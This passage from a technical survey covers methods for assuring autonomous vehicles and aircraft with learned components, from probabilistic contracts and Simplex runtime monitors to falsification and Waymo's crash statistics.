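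Each contract in ScenicProver is a statement about traces. A trace satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. For each contract, the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that a random trace satisfies it, and a level of confidence in that bound. "At least 95%, with 99.9% confidence" means that if engineers repeated the procedure many times, the bound would be correct at least 999 times in 1,000. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

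- **Tests.** It runs random simulations, counts those that satisfy the contract and computes the bound with a standard statistical formula.
- **Proofs.** Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that every possible trace satisfies the contract. The probability is then 1.
- **Assumptions.** Engineers enter a probability and a confidence that they have taken from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's specification.

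Operators then modify or combine the contracts. Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one that follows from it, without changing the probability bound. Composition joins the contracts of different components, while conjunction and strong merge join two contracts of the same component. The three operators that join contracts use the union bound, so each step weakens the probability guarantee.

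Vin and colleagues added an operator called weak merge for contracts that cover different conditions. Suppose a contract holds with probability at least p₁ when condition A is true and at least p₂ when it is false. Then the combined contract holds with probability at least:

p₁ × P(A) + p₂ × (1 − P(A))

If engineers can prove that the contract holds whenever A is true, p₁ is 1, and they can spend all their testing time on the remaining conditions. The tool also prints the argument as a tree, so a reader can trace the final number back to each test, proof and assumption.

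### The braking and drone studies

In the braking study, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, the median must also be accurate to 0.1 m, because it is either the radar or laser reading, or a camera reading that lies between them.

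This proof covers 35% of the simulated conditions. Eight hours of testing on the rest gave a lower bound of 93.34% on the probability that the distance contract holds. The weak merge formula then gives 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.9334, or about 95.7%. The tool reports 95.59% because it uses counts of sampled runs instead of the exact share. Vin and colleagues also assume that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs, so the union bound gives 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59% for the whole system.

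The drone in their other study has to fly along a wall without coming within 1 m of it or of the floor. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assume limits on the errors of both estimates in light wind with good reception, and on how far the drone's movement departs from its commands. Under those conditions they could prove the drone safe, which left 47% of the scenes to test. The table compares the results after eight hours with those from testing alone:

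| Study | Conditions covered by proof | Bound from testing alone | Bound with proofs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

In the braking study, the combined method achieved a better bound in 15 minutes than testing alone did in eight hours.

The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone study, which is about equally complex, in a few minutes. This is safe because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI could not produce a false theorem. The effort of writing proofs has long discouraged engineers from using them, but for this kind of argument it may soon be negligible.

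### What the bounds depend on

Neither study contains a trained neural network. In the braking study, the camera's reading is the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's position estimates are its true position plus errors. Random errors like these are much easier to handle than the errors of a network that misses the same obstacle in every image.

The braking proof would still hold with a real network, because it places no requirement on the camera. Whenever the radar and laser are accurate, the median is accurate even if the camera's readings are random numbers. This is a success for compositional reasoning, since the engineers have arranged the components so that the learned one can't make the median inaccurate when the other two are accurate. But the proof relies on those other sensors. In rain, or behind a narrow vehicle, the camera's accuracy matters, and the engineers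 have to rely on testing again.

The assumed figures also limit the result. If the brakes' contract holds in only 99% of runs, more testing cannot raise the bound for the whole car above 99%. Engineers would also have to show that this 99% applies to the mix of speeds and roads in the simulation.

The test counts for the braking study do not fit the argument well. In the conditions that the proof does not cover, 197 of 3,643 valid runs (5.4%) violated the distance contract. If no run in the other conditions violated it, tests across all conditions should find violations in about 3.6% of runs. The test without proofs found violations in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%) instead of the expected 128 or so, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. That test may have used a harder mix of conditions. The simulated radar or laser may also sometimes exceed the 0.1 m limit that the proof assumes,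 in which case 94.59% would be too high even for the simulator.

ScenicProver also assumes that all pieces of evidence are independent, so that it can multiply their confidence levels. For the braking car, 0.999 × 0.999 gives 99.8%. The assumption makes little difference here, because the union bound gives almost exactly the same figure without it. An error in the simulator is more worrying, since it could affect every test at once. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

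They also suggest that engineers who change one component need to recheck only that component. This is true of proofs, which cover every possible trace, but not generally of test results, because a new braking controller also changes what the sensors encounter.

Finally, the bounds are still far above one failure in a billion. In the drone study, no simulated flight violated the contract. Testing alone provided 1,752 successful flights. The combined method simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as successes because the proof covered them. The proof doubled the evidence and halved the highest plausible failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19% of flights. At that pace, showing with the same confidence that fewer than one flight in a billion fails would take about 1,700 years of computing. More computers would shorten this. A proof reduces testing only in proportion to the conditions it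 covers, so to reduce testing a millionfold, engineers would have to prove the drone safe in all but a millionth of conditions.

### Showing that a network meets its contract

Nobody has a way to show that a large network meets its contract throughout the operational domain. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check infeasible and monitor the network instead, Astorga and colleagues rely on tests, and Vin and colleagues use simulation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires a perception contract to cover the network's behaviour over "at least some part" of the relevant environments.

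Statistics can partly fill the gap. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) estimate limits on a network's error from recorded runs. Suppose engineers record 999 drives, note the largest error in each and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If another drive comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 99% chance that its largest error will be no greater than the 990th in the list. This method, called conformal prediction, needs no knowledge of how the network works.

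A single limit for the whole drive is often too loose to be useful, because one bad moment determines it. Separate limits for each moment require many recorded drives. To achieve 99% over 100 steps by the union bound, each step needs 99.99%, which takes at least 9,999 drives. Geng and colleagues instead divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and compute a limit for each, since a camera may blur at high speed or a laser may reflect badly at certain angles. They then use these limits to calculate which states the vehicle could reach, as verification tools do for neural controllers.

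They tried this on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser sensor. In both, the sets of reachable states were much smaller than with time-dependent limits, so the method can prove safety in more cases. The result is close to a perception contract with a probability attached, but it applies only to runs that resemble the recorded ones and requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion.

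Peper and colleagues examine whether such a guarantee still holds in a new environment. They build a model of the system from data and verify a property of it, such as that at least 95% of runs are safe. Then they collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that the model still describes them. If this probability is 90%, engineers can be 90% confident that at least 95% of runs there are safe. On a simulated car, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. Engineers can therefore tell when a guarantee no longer applies, but only after gathering data in the new conditions. Peper and colleagues note that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined such shifts.

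Engineers can also restrict the operational domain to conditions in which the contract holds. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025) does this for a visual landing system, using rendered scenes and images from Google Earth. The method works for environments that a finite list of parameters can describe. Such a list may be enough for one runway in varying light, but a city street contains too many things that nobody would think to include.

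### Interfaces for foundation models

A vehicle may now use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can interpret images, answer questions and propose actions. Writing a contract for such a model is harder still, because its outputs can be almost anything. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues set out a research agenda for this problem. They recommend that engineers stop trying to prove the model correct and instead control how the rest of the system uses its outputs.

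The main proposal is a symbolic interface, in which the foundation model would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions, speeds and relations. Conventional software would then plan from this description. Engineers can write precise rules about a list of objects, for example that the car must keep 2 m away from every pedestrian, and prove that the planner obeys them. They cannot do this for pixels or the numbers inside a network.

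Zheng and colleagues want the interface to have its own contract. It would specify the units, coordinates and object types, how long each observation stays valid, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it. The model would have to output "unknown" when it could not determine a value, so that the planner would not use a guess as fact. Engineers would also verify each conversion between formats, because a conversion that drops the uncertainty can make later reasoning wrong even if every field has the right type. Such a contract might have exposed the reliance of the path predictor in Uber's test car on steady labels.

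They would also use foundation models to help with engineering tasks, such as drafting specifications, tests and proofs. Independent programs such as proof checkers would accept or reject the results, as Lean did with the proofs Claude Code wrote for the drone. This works only when someone can state what a correct result is. A checker can confirm that a planner obeys a formula for "maintain a safe distance", but people still have to judge whether the formula expresses what they meant.

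In their agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose that researchers begin with tasks whose results a program can check, then combine contracts across realistic systems, and later certify complete vehicles that also have monitors and fallback controllers. Researchers would verify foundation models directly only after that, starting with small models that screen the outputs of larger ones. Zheng and colleagues regard verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model as a distant challenge and argue that engineers should not have to wait for it.

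They report no experiment that tests the whole scheme, and they acknowledge its main weakness. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, the planner can satisfy every rule and still hit the pedestrian. The interface makes the required contract much easier to write, since "the list includes every pedestrian within 50 m" is clear. But engineers still have to show that the model satisfies it for real images, which is the same problem they face with the 3 m bound.

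## Monitors and fallback controllers at run time

Engineers can also design the system so that its safety does not depend on the network meeting its contract. A small conventional program monitors the learned component and switches to a fallback controller before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover. The engineers then need to verify only this program and the fallback. Most versions of this approach, called runtime assurance, derive from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s.

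### How the Simplex architecture works

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operational limit. The braking car is in an admissible state as long as it has not hit the obstacle, even if it is 5 m away at 20 m/s and will crash. The monitor therefore works with a smaller set, the recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines these as the states from which the fallback, if it takes over, will keep all future states admissible.

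The system repeats four steps, typically many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates which states the system could be in at the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If all of these states are recoverable, the system carries out the command.
4. If any of them is not, the fallback takes over at once.

The safety proof is another induction over time. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. Each time the monitor accepts a command, the next state is recoverable too. The first time it rejects one, the system is still in a recoverable state, so the fallback can keep it safe from there.

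This proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller proposes commands at random, and it still holds after the controller is retrained. But it requires a correct monitor and fallback, an accurate model of the machine's motion, and a correct measurement of the machine's current state.

Some designs do not require engineers to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that could follow the learned controller's next command. The monitor checks the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it as an escape plan and accepts the learned command. Otherwise the system follows the escape plan from the previous step. Mehmood and colleagues used this design to prove that groups of modelled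 F-16 aircraft avoid collisions under neural controllers that occasionally give unsafe commands.

### The braking car with a monitor

For the braking car, the fallback releases the throttle and brakes fully until the car stops. A state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. With 0.1 s of delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the state is recoverable if:

d ≥ 0.1v + v²/16

This requires 27 m at 20 m/s and about 7 m at 10 m/s. The monitor has to act earlier than that, because the car keeps moving until the next check. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s could cover 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s by the next check. It would then need another 27.8 m, so the monitor must hand over to the fallback if the obstacle is less than 29.8 m away, almost the same as the original 30 m threshold.

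According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, engineers commonly shrink the recoverable set by a margin for how far the state can change in one time step. A monitor that examines the proposed command can wait slightly longer before switching to the fallback controller. If the command is to hold the current speed, 29 m is enough.

Engineers could now let a network of any size drive the car. The monitor intervenes only if the network fails to brake in time, and the fallback then stops the car. They still need a reliable distance measurement, which here would come from the radar. If the radar can read up to 1 m too high, they raise the threshold to 30.8 m.

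### Shields and blended commands

Full braking is a drastic response to a slightly unsafe command. A shield is a monitor that corrects individual commands, for instance by replacing a forbidden one with the nearest safe one. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes such a filter for spacecraft run by neural controllers. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and modifies the others. Its designers added graded interventions so that an unsafe command would not end the mission.

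A system called Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested on a fighter jet, mixes the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − λ) × primary command + λ × fallback command

The fallback's share of control, λ = e^(−βh), is 1 at the edge of the recoverable set and falls exponentially as the margin h grows. If β were 0.01 per foot, the share would be 37% at a margin of 100 ft and 5% at 300 ft.

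Guardrails finds the margin by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from the current state. The state is recoverable if the simulated aircraft completes the manoeuvre without breaking a limit, and h is the smallest margin along the way. Engineers therefore don't need to compute the whole recoverable set in advance, which is very hard for a system with many variables.

### Results from aircraft

The best-known monitor of this type in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these.

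Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot, who also cannot be verified. Guardrails also monitored a human pilot when it was tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. It had to enforce limits on altitude, position and g-force over 14 test points in five flights. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 ft while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. In others, the pilot repeatedly banked towards a virtual boundary. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits every time.

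Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in some tests. Guardrails limited only the commanded g-force, and its simplified model did not predict that the aircraft would overshoot the command. The error was small, but it shows that the guarantee is only as accurate as the model. Fourteen test points without a failure are also weak evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

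The same aircraft has also flown under learned controllers. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 such flights in December 2022. An official involved in the tests said engineers could update the AI agents after a flight and fly the new versions within hours because of the aircraft's safety trip system, which disengages an experimental controller when the aircraft exceeds set limits. The evidence for the safety system does not depend on which agent is flying, which is a considerable advantage when components change often.

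DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reported that the X-62 made 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights in one 2026 experiment. Test pilots remain on board to disengage the AI if necessary, according to The Aviationist (2026). Edwards Air Force Base reported that pilots never had to use the safety switch in the earlier AI dogfight tests. That is encouraging, but because a human pilot was an extra fallback, these flights do not show how safe the aircraft would be with an automatic monitor alone.

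*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a monitor for a neural network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path and compares the network's plan with one from a backup planner. The demonstrations included an intentionally defective network. Separately, a neural network verifier had shown that a backup was needed when it found that a collision-avoidance network did not always turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

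### Monitors that share the network's perception

If the braking car has no radar and the monitor gets its distance from the camera network, then when the network overestimates the distance, both the monitor and the controller use the wrong value. The car's safety again depends on the network's 3 m bound. With Simplex, designers don't have to trust a learned controller, but they still have to trust learned perception unless the monitor has another source of information.

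Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the monitor a separate obstacle detector that applies conventional geometry to lidar measurements. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance. The condition is y ≥ kx + b, where y is the height, x is the distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

This condition also limits the car's speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The detector finds a 0.5 m obstacle from 30 m away, which is just enough distance for the car to stop from 20 m/s. But it finds a 0.4 m obstacle only from 20 m, so the car would have to slow to about 16 m/s. The camera network might recognize the smaller obstacle from 100 m, but the proof cannot depend on that.

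Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. To simulate a learned driver that always fails to detect an obstacle, they recorded the driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a monitor and stopped in all ten with the lidar monitor.

They also prove that a monitor that uses a learned component's output must not use anything that the monitored component also relies on, because one fault could then mislead both. For example, if a learned program cleans up the lidar data before the network and the monitor receive it, the program might delete an obstacle from the data, and both would miss it.

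Their monitor does use the learned driver's lane estimates, to decide which obstacles are in other lanes and can be ignored. They consider this safe because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's outputs. But one network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, so a single bad input could make both wrong, just as redundant sensors can fail together. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the lane estimates are correct.

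They describe the added risk when both detectors fail as marginal, but it can be large under their own formula. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, that a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if the monitor fails to act, and that a lane error stops the monitor from acting half the time. When both detectors fail, the probability of an accident is 10% with a monitor that ignores lanes, about 50% with one that uses them (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5), and 91% with no monitor.

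The monitor also needs separate computing resources. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor and the complex controller run on the same computer, a crash of that computer stops both. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of uncrewed aircraft in which assurance functions ran independently of the unverified autopilot.

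### When stopping is not safe

A car's fallback can usually be to stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The fallback in the Guardrails tests was a level 180° turn away from the boundary. A jet flying at 200 m/s in a 60° bank has a turn radius of about 2.4 km, so a jet heading straight for a boundary must begin the turn at least that far away. A 75° bank reduces the radius to about 1.1 km but subjects the pilot to 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit in the tests. The fallback does not cover where the jet flies after the turn or how it lands.

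Even for a car, stopping is not always safe. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and during the San Francisco power cut, stationary robotaxis added to the congestion. The recoverable set also depends on what other road users might do. The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues covers stationary obstacles and extends to those moving away from the car, but it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

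If the monitor had to allow for every pedestrian who might step out, the car would have to slow down well before passing anyone close to the kerb, because it needs about 7 m to stop from 10 m/s. On a busy street, it might hardly move. In practice, designers have to assume that pedestrians usually behave predictably, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Switching too late or too often

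The monitor switches too late if its model is too optimistic. The threshold of 29.8 m assumes a dry road. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², a car that begins its emergency stop at that distance hits the obstacle at 11 m/s (40 km/h). Engineers can add a margin, but a larger margin causes more unnecessary interventions.

Bansal and colleagues tested for unnecessary braking by placing an obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger. Without lane information, the monitor braked anyway, and the car completed its route in only one of ten runs. With lane information, the car completed seven of ten, usually by releasing the throttle instead of braking. In a separate test with an obstacle in the car's own lane, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the learned planner and requested a new plan. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed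 lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

Needless interventions can make a system less safe, because they give people a reason to weaken or disable the monitor. Uber added its one-second braking pause because of false alarms. Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, according to Air Combat Command's summary of its requirements.

Control can also alternate rapidly between the two controllers. When the pilot in the Guardrails test kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the fallback's share of control rose and fell. Giving the fallback more control near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control. In a system that switches completely, engineers can set a stricter condition for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025)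 describes a system that returns control to the learned controller only when the system is both safe and stable.

### Rules that depend on meaning

A monitor can check a distance with a lidar and some arithmetic, but many traffic rules depend on what objects are. To enforce "give way to an ambulance", the monitor has to recognize an ambulance, and that probably requires another neural network. The monitor would then also lack the specification that was missing for the component it was supposed to check. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between physical observations and concepts is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty.

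Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a physical one. The lidar monitor detects obstacles without classifying them, so it can keep the car from hitting pedestrians by keeping it from hitting anything. But the physical rule may be too strict. A car might reasonably keep 2 m away from every pedestrian, but if it had to keep that distance from every object, it could not drive down a narrow street between parked cars. Engineers can also sometimes change the surroundings, for example by having traffic lights transmit their colour by radio. Neither approach would help a car interpret a police officer's hand signals.

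### Checking the assumptions during operation

The wet-road crash happens because the monitor checks the car's state but not the assumption behind its own calculation. Engineers can also monitor such assumptions, including those in component contracts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an architecture that enforces assume-guarantee contracts this way at run time.

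Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, in *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, applied the idea to a patrol drone. They tested its planning software on the assumption that the drone would stay inside a tube around its planned path. The manufacturer's flight controller did not always keep it there. At high speed, the drone overshot corners and entered areas with obstacles. They added a monitor that switches to a recovery controller when it predicts that the drone will leave the tube. In one experiment, the recovery controller took over several times, returning control each time, and the drone completed its mission safely. The earlier test results for the planner remained relevant because the monitor enforced the assumption they depended on.

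An assumption about a named quantity, such as speed or rain, is fairly easy to check if the car has a suitable sensor, but the check can come too late. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m from the obstacle, when its sensors detect that the road has become wet. It now needs 42 m to stop, so it is outside the recoverable set for a wet road. To prevent this, the monitor would have to treat the road as wet whenever rain was likely, and slow the car in advance.

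Checking that an image resembles those used to train and test the network is much harder. Detectors usually compute a score for how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One method in Cofer's list of tools, Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection, estimates how much the network's output depends on aspects of its weights that the training data did not determine. If it depends on them heavily, the output is probably unreliable. Cofer gives no detection or false-alarm rates for this method.

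A detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful in a car. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To reduce this to one an hour, engineers would have to lower the rate to 1 in 36,000. Setting a stricter alarm threshold to do this would make the detector miss more unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row would help against isolated errors but delay the response.

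The detection rate is also hard to measure, because engineers can test the detector only on conditions they have thought of. Even if the 95% figure held everywhere and one drive in 1,000 left the operational domain, the car would enter unfamiliar conditions without an alarm in one drive in 20,000. Most of those drives might end safely, but the detector alone cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion.

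Monitors of this kind implement much of what Topcu and colleagues proposed in *Assured Autonomy*. The paper calls for designs that limit the influence of hard-to-verify components and rigorously check their outputs, as a Simplex monitor does. It also calls for engineers to keep revalidating assumptions and revising the design after a provisional verification. It notes that these checks must fit within the computing power, energy and cooling available on the machine, and that handing control to a human operator can introduce failures of its own.

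Revising the design matters because a monitor can enforce only the limits it is given. During some of the Guardrails flights, the jet lost speed rapidly. The model used in the tests left out changes in airspeed, and none of the limits covered them, so the loss of speed did not trigger the monitor. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

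## Testing and certifying the whole system

Tests of a whole system can expose missing requirements because they don't depend on anyone having written the right contracts for its parts. They need only a rule that an observer can check from outside, such as "the car never hits the obstacle ahead". The Guardrails monitor, for example, had no airspeed limit, and only flights of the complete aircraft revealed that it needed one.

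A single crash proves that the system breaks this rule. Safe runs prove much less, and how much depends on how the engineers chose them. If they drew the runs at random from the conditions of use, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If they chose the runs to provoke a crash, they will probably find one sooner, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the results. For example, they can't conclude that the car crashes 5% of the time because it crashed in 50 of 1,000 such simulated runs, or that the rate is below 0.3% because it crashed in none of them.

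### Searching for a failure

Such a search is called falsification. The search program first turns the rule into a score for each run, called robustness, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For the braking car, robustness is the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle during the run. A run in which the car stops 4 m short scores 4, and one in which it stops 0.5 m short scores 0.5. If the car fails to stop in time and the simulator does not model the impact, the car drives through the obstacle and the distance becomes negative.

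This score shows which of two safe runs came closer to a crash. The program can start with any safe run, change the speed or the starting distance slightly, keep the change if it lowers the score, and repeat this until the score falls below zero.

A camera makes the search much harder because the program must also choose an image, and there are far too many possible images to try. The robustness score may also drop without warning from a safe value to one that indicates a crash, because a network can recognize an obstacle in one position and miss it in another.

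Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore divided the search between a model of the system and an analysis of the network. Their simulated car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. A radar measures the distance within 30 m, and beyond that a camera and an image classifier have to spot the obstacle. The method has five steps:

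1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the combinations of speed and distance that are safe.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the useless one. Only here can the classifier's answer make the difference between a safe run and a crash.
4. Test the real classifier alone on pictures that match these combinations, and collect its mistakes.
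5. Put the mistakes back into the full simulation and calculate the robustness of each run.

For the fourth step, they generated pictures from three numbers: the other car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, a well-known classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. A run that started at 27 mph and 45 m had a robustness of −23.86 with the other car in the middle. When they moved that car to the side, where AlexNet recognized it, the robustness of the same run was 9.09.

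Not every candidate led to a crash. At 25 mph, a run starting from 40 m ended in a crash, with a score of −24.60, but one starting from 45 m did not, scoring 7.67. A car with good brakes can stop from 25 mph in about 9 m, so the way the simulated controller used its radar probably also contributed to the crash. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the braking system does not use the camera at that range.

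In a second study, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows on the road. It was right on 95% of its validation images, but most of the mistakes the search found made the simulated car hit the cow.

This method also reasons from parts to the whole, but mistakes in that reasoning do less harm here than in a proof. If the analysis of the network is poor, the engineers waste some simulations, but they still count a failure only when the complete system crashes. When it doesn't crash, they learn nothing certain. Dreossi and colleagues write that for systems of this kind "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". They suggest that the same division could support a proof if someone could cover the whole region where the classifier matters. That would mean covering every picture the camera might take there, and the same difficulty blocks a proof of the 3 m bound.

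Later tools made the search easier to use. VerifAI, which the same Berkeley group released in 2019, looks for what the failing cases have in common and generates new training images from them. Scenic, the language behind ScenicProver, lets engineers search over whole traffic situations instead of three numbers.

### How far to trust a simulator

A simulator may produce a crash that could not happen on the road, and the engineers lose some time as a result. It is more serious when the simulator misses a crash that does happen on the road, because its results have left the engineers with false confidence.

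Engineers can measure how much simulation differs from reality by repeating simulated tests on real machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where to grip and how hard, and checked them by proof and by monitoring. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation exceeded what the physical hardware could do. In 2020, Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests of an automated car on a test track. Most of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, but a sizeable minority were not.

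Even with a perfect simulator, testers would still have to choose which situations to simulate. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) object to treating a low accident rate per simulated mile as nearly a guarantee of safety, because "not all simulated miles are equally effective". A billion miles on an empty motorway would be little evidence that a vehicle is safe at a school crossing. Testers of conventional software can at least measure what share of the code their tests have run. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a complete list of the requirements and possible scenarios.

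Researchers want simulators to be realistic and also to keep an explicit record of the situation, such as which vehicle is in which lane, so that a program can automatically check whether vehicles follow the traffic rules. These aims conflict in practice because many industrial simulators run on game engines, whose designers cared mainly about appearance.

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by grouping situations that should have the same outcome and testing one from each group. For example, two approaches to a junction that differ only in the colour of a parked van would belong to the same group. This saves a lot of work with conventional software, but it is risky with a learned component. A network may well recognize a red van and miss a white one against a bright sky, so engineers also have to test whether situations in the same group actually have the same outcome.

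Despite these problems, Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate an entire autonomous system. This seems right for a car in city traffic, but it is too strong a claim for every system with a learned component, because verification tools have proved some small closed-loop systems safe.

### What Waymo's miles show

Field data avoid the simulator gap, since the roads and the other drivers are real. The best independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to 2024.

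The hard part was deciding what to count as a crash. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining one to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag opened, for example, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Across all companies, they kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on.

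Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes. Chance cannot explain so large a difference. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

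The researchers' judgments about which crashes to exclude are a bigger source of uncertainty than chance. But the difference between Waymo and human drivers would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of Waymo's crashes. This seems unlikely, especially since Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which are harder to dismiss as trivial, was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A prediction for San Francisco based on the Phoenix figure would have been far too optimistic.

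Waymo's own figures cover more miles and separate crashes by severity. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers, and 92% fewer with pedestrians. EVwire relays the company's totals for 220 million miles up to March 2026. The differences and percentages in this table are Waymo's, and the approximate numbers of crashes follow from them:

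| Outcome | Difference | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 707 fewer | 82% | 155 | 862 |
| Airbag opened | 306 fewer | 82% | 67 | 373 |
| Serious injury or death | 45 fewer | 94% | 3 | 48 |

Waymo has driven enough miles to support a firm conclusion about injuries and airbag deployments. Serious injuries are so rare that the estimate for them depends on about three crashes. The true reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. Some cities have too few miles, and Waymo leaves them out of its charts.

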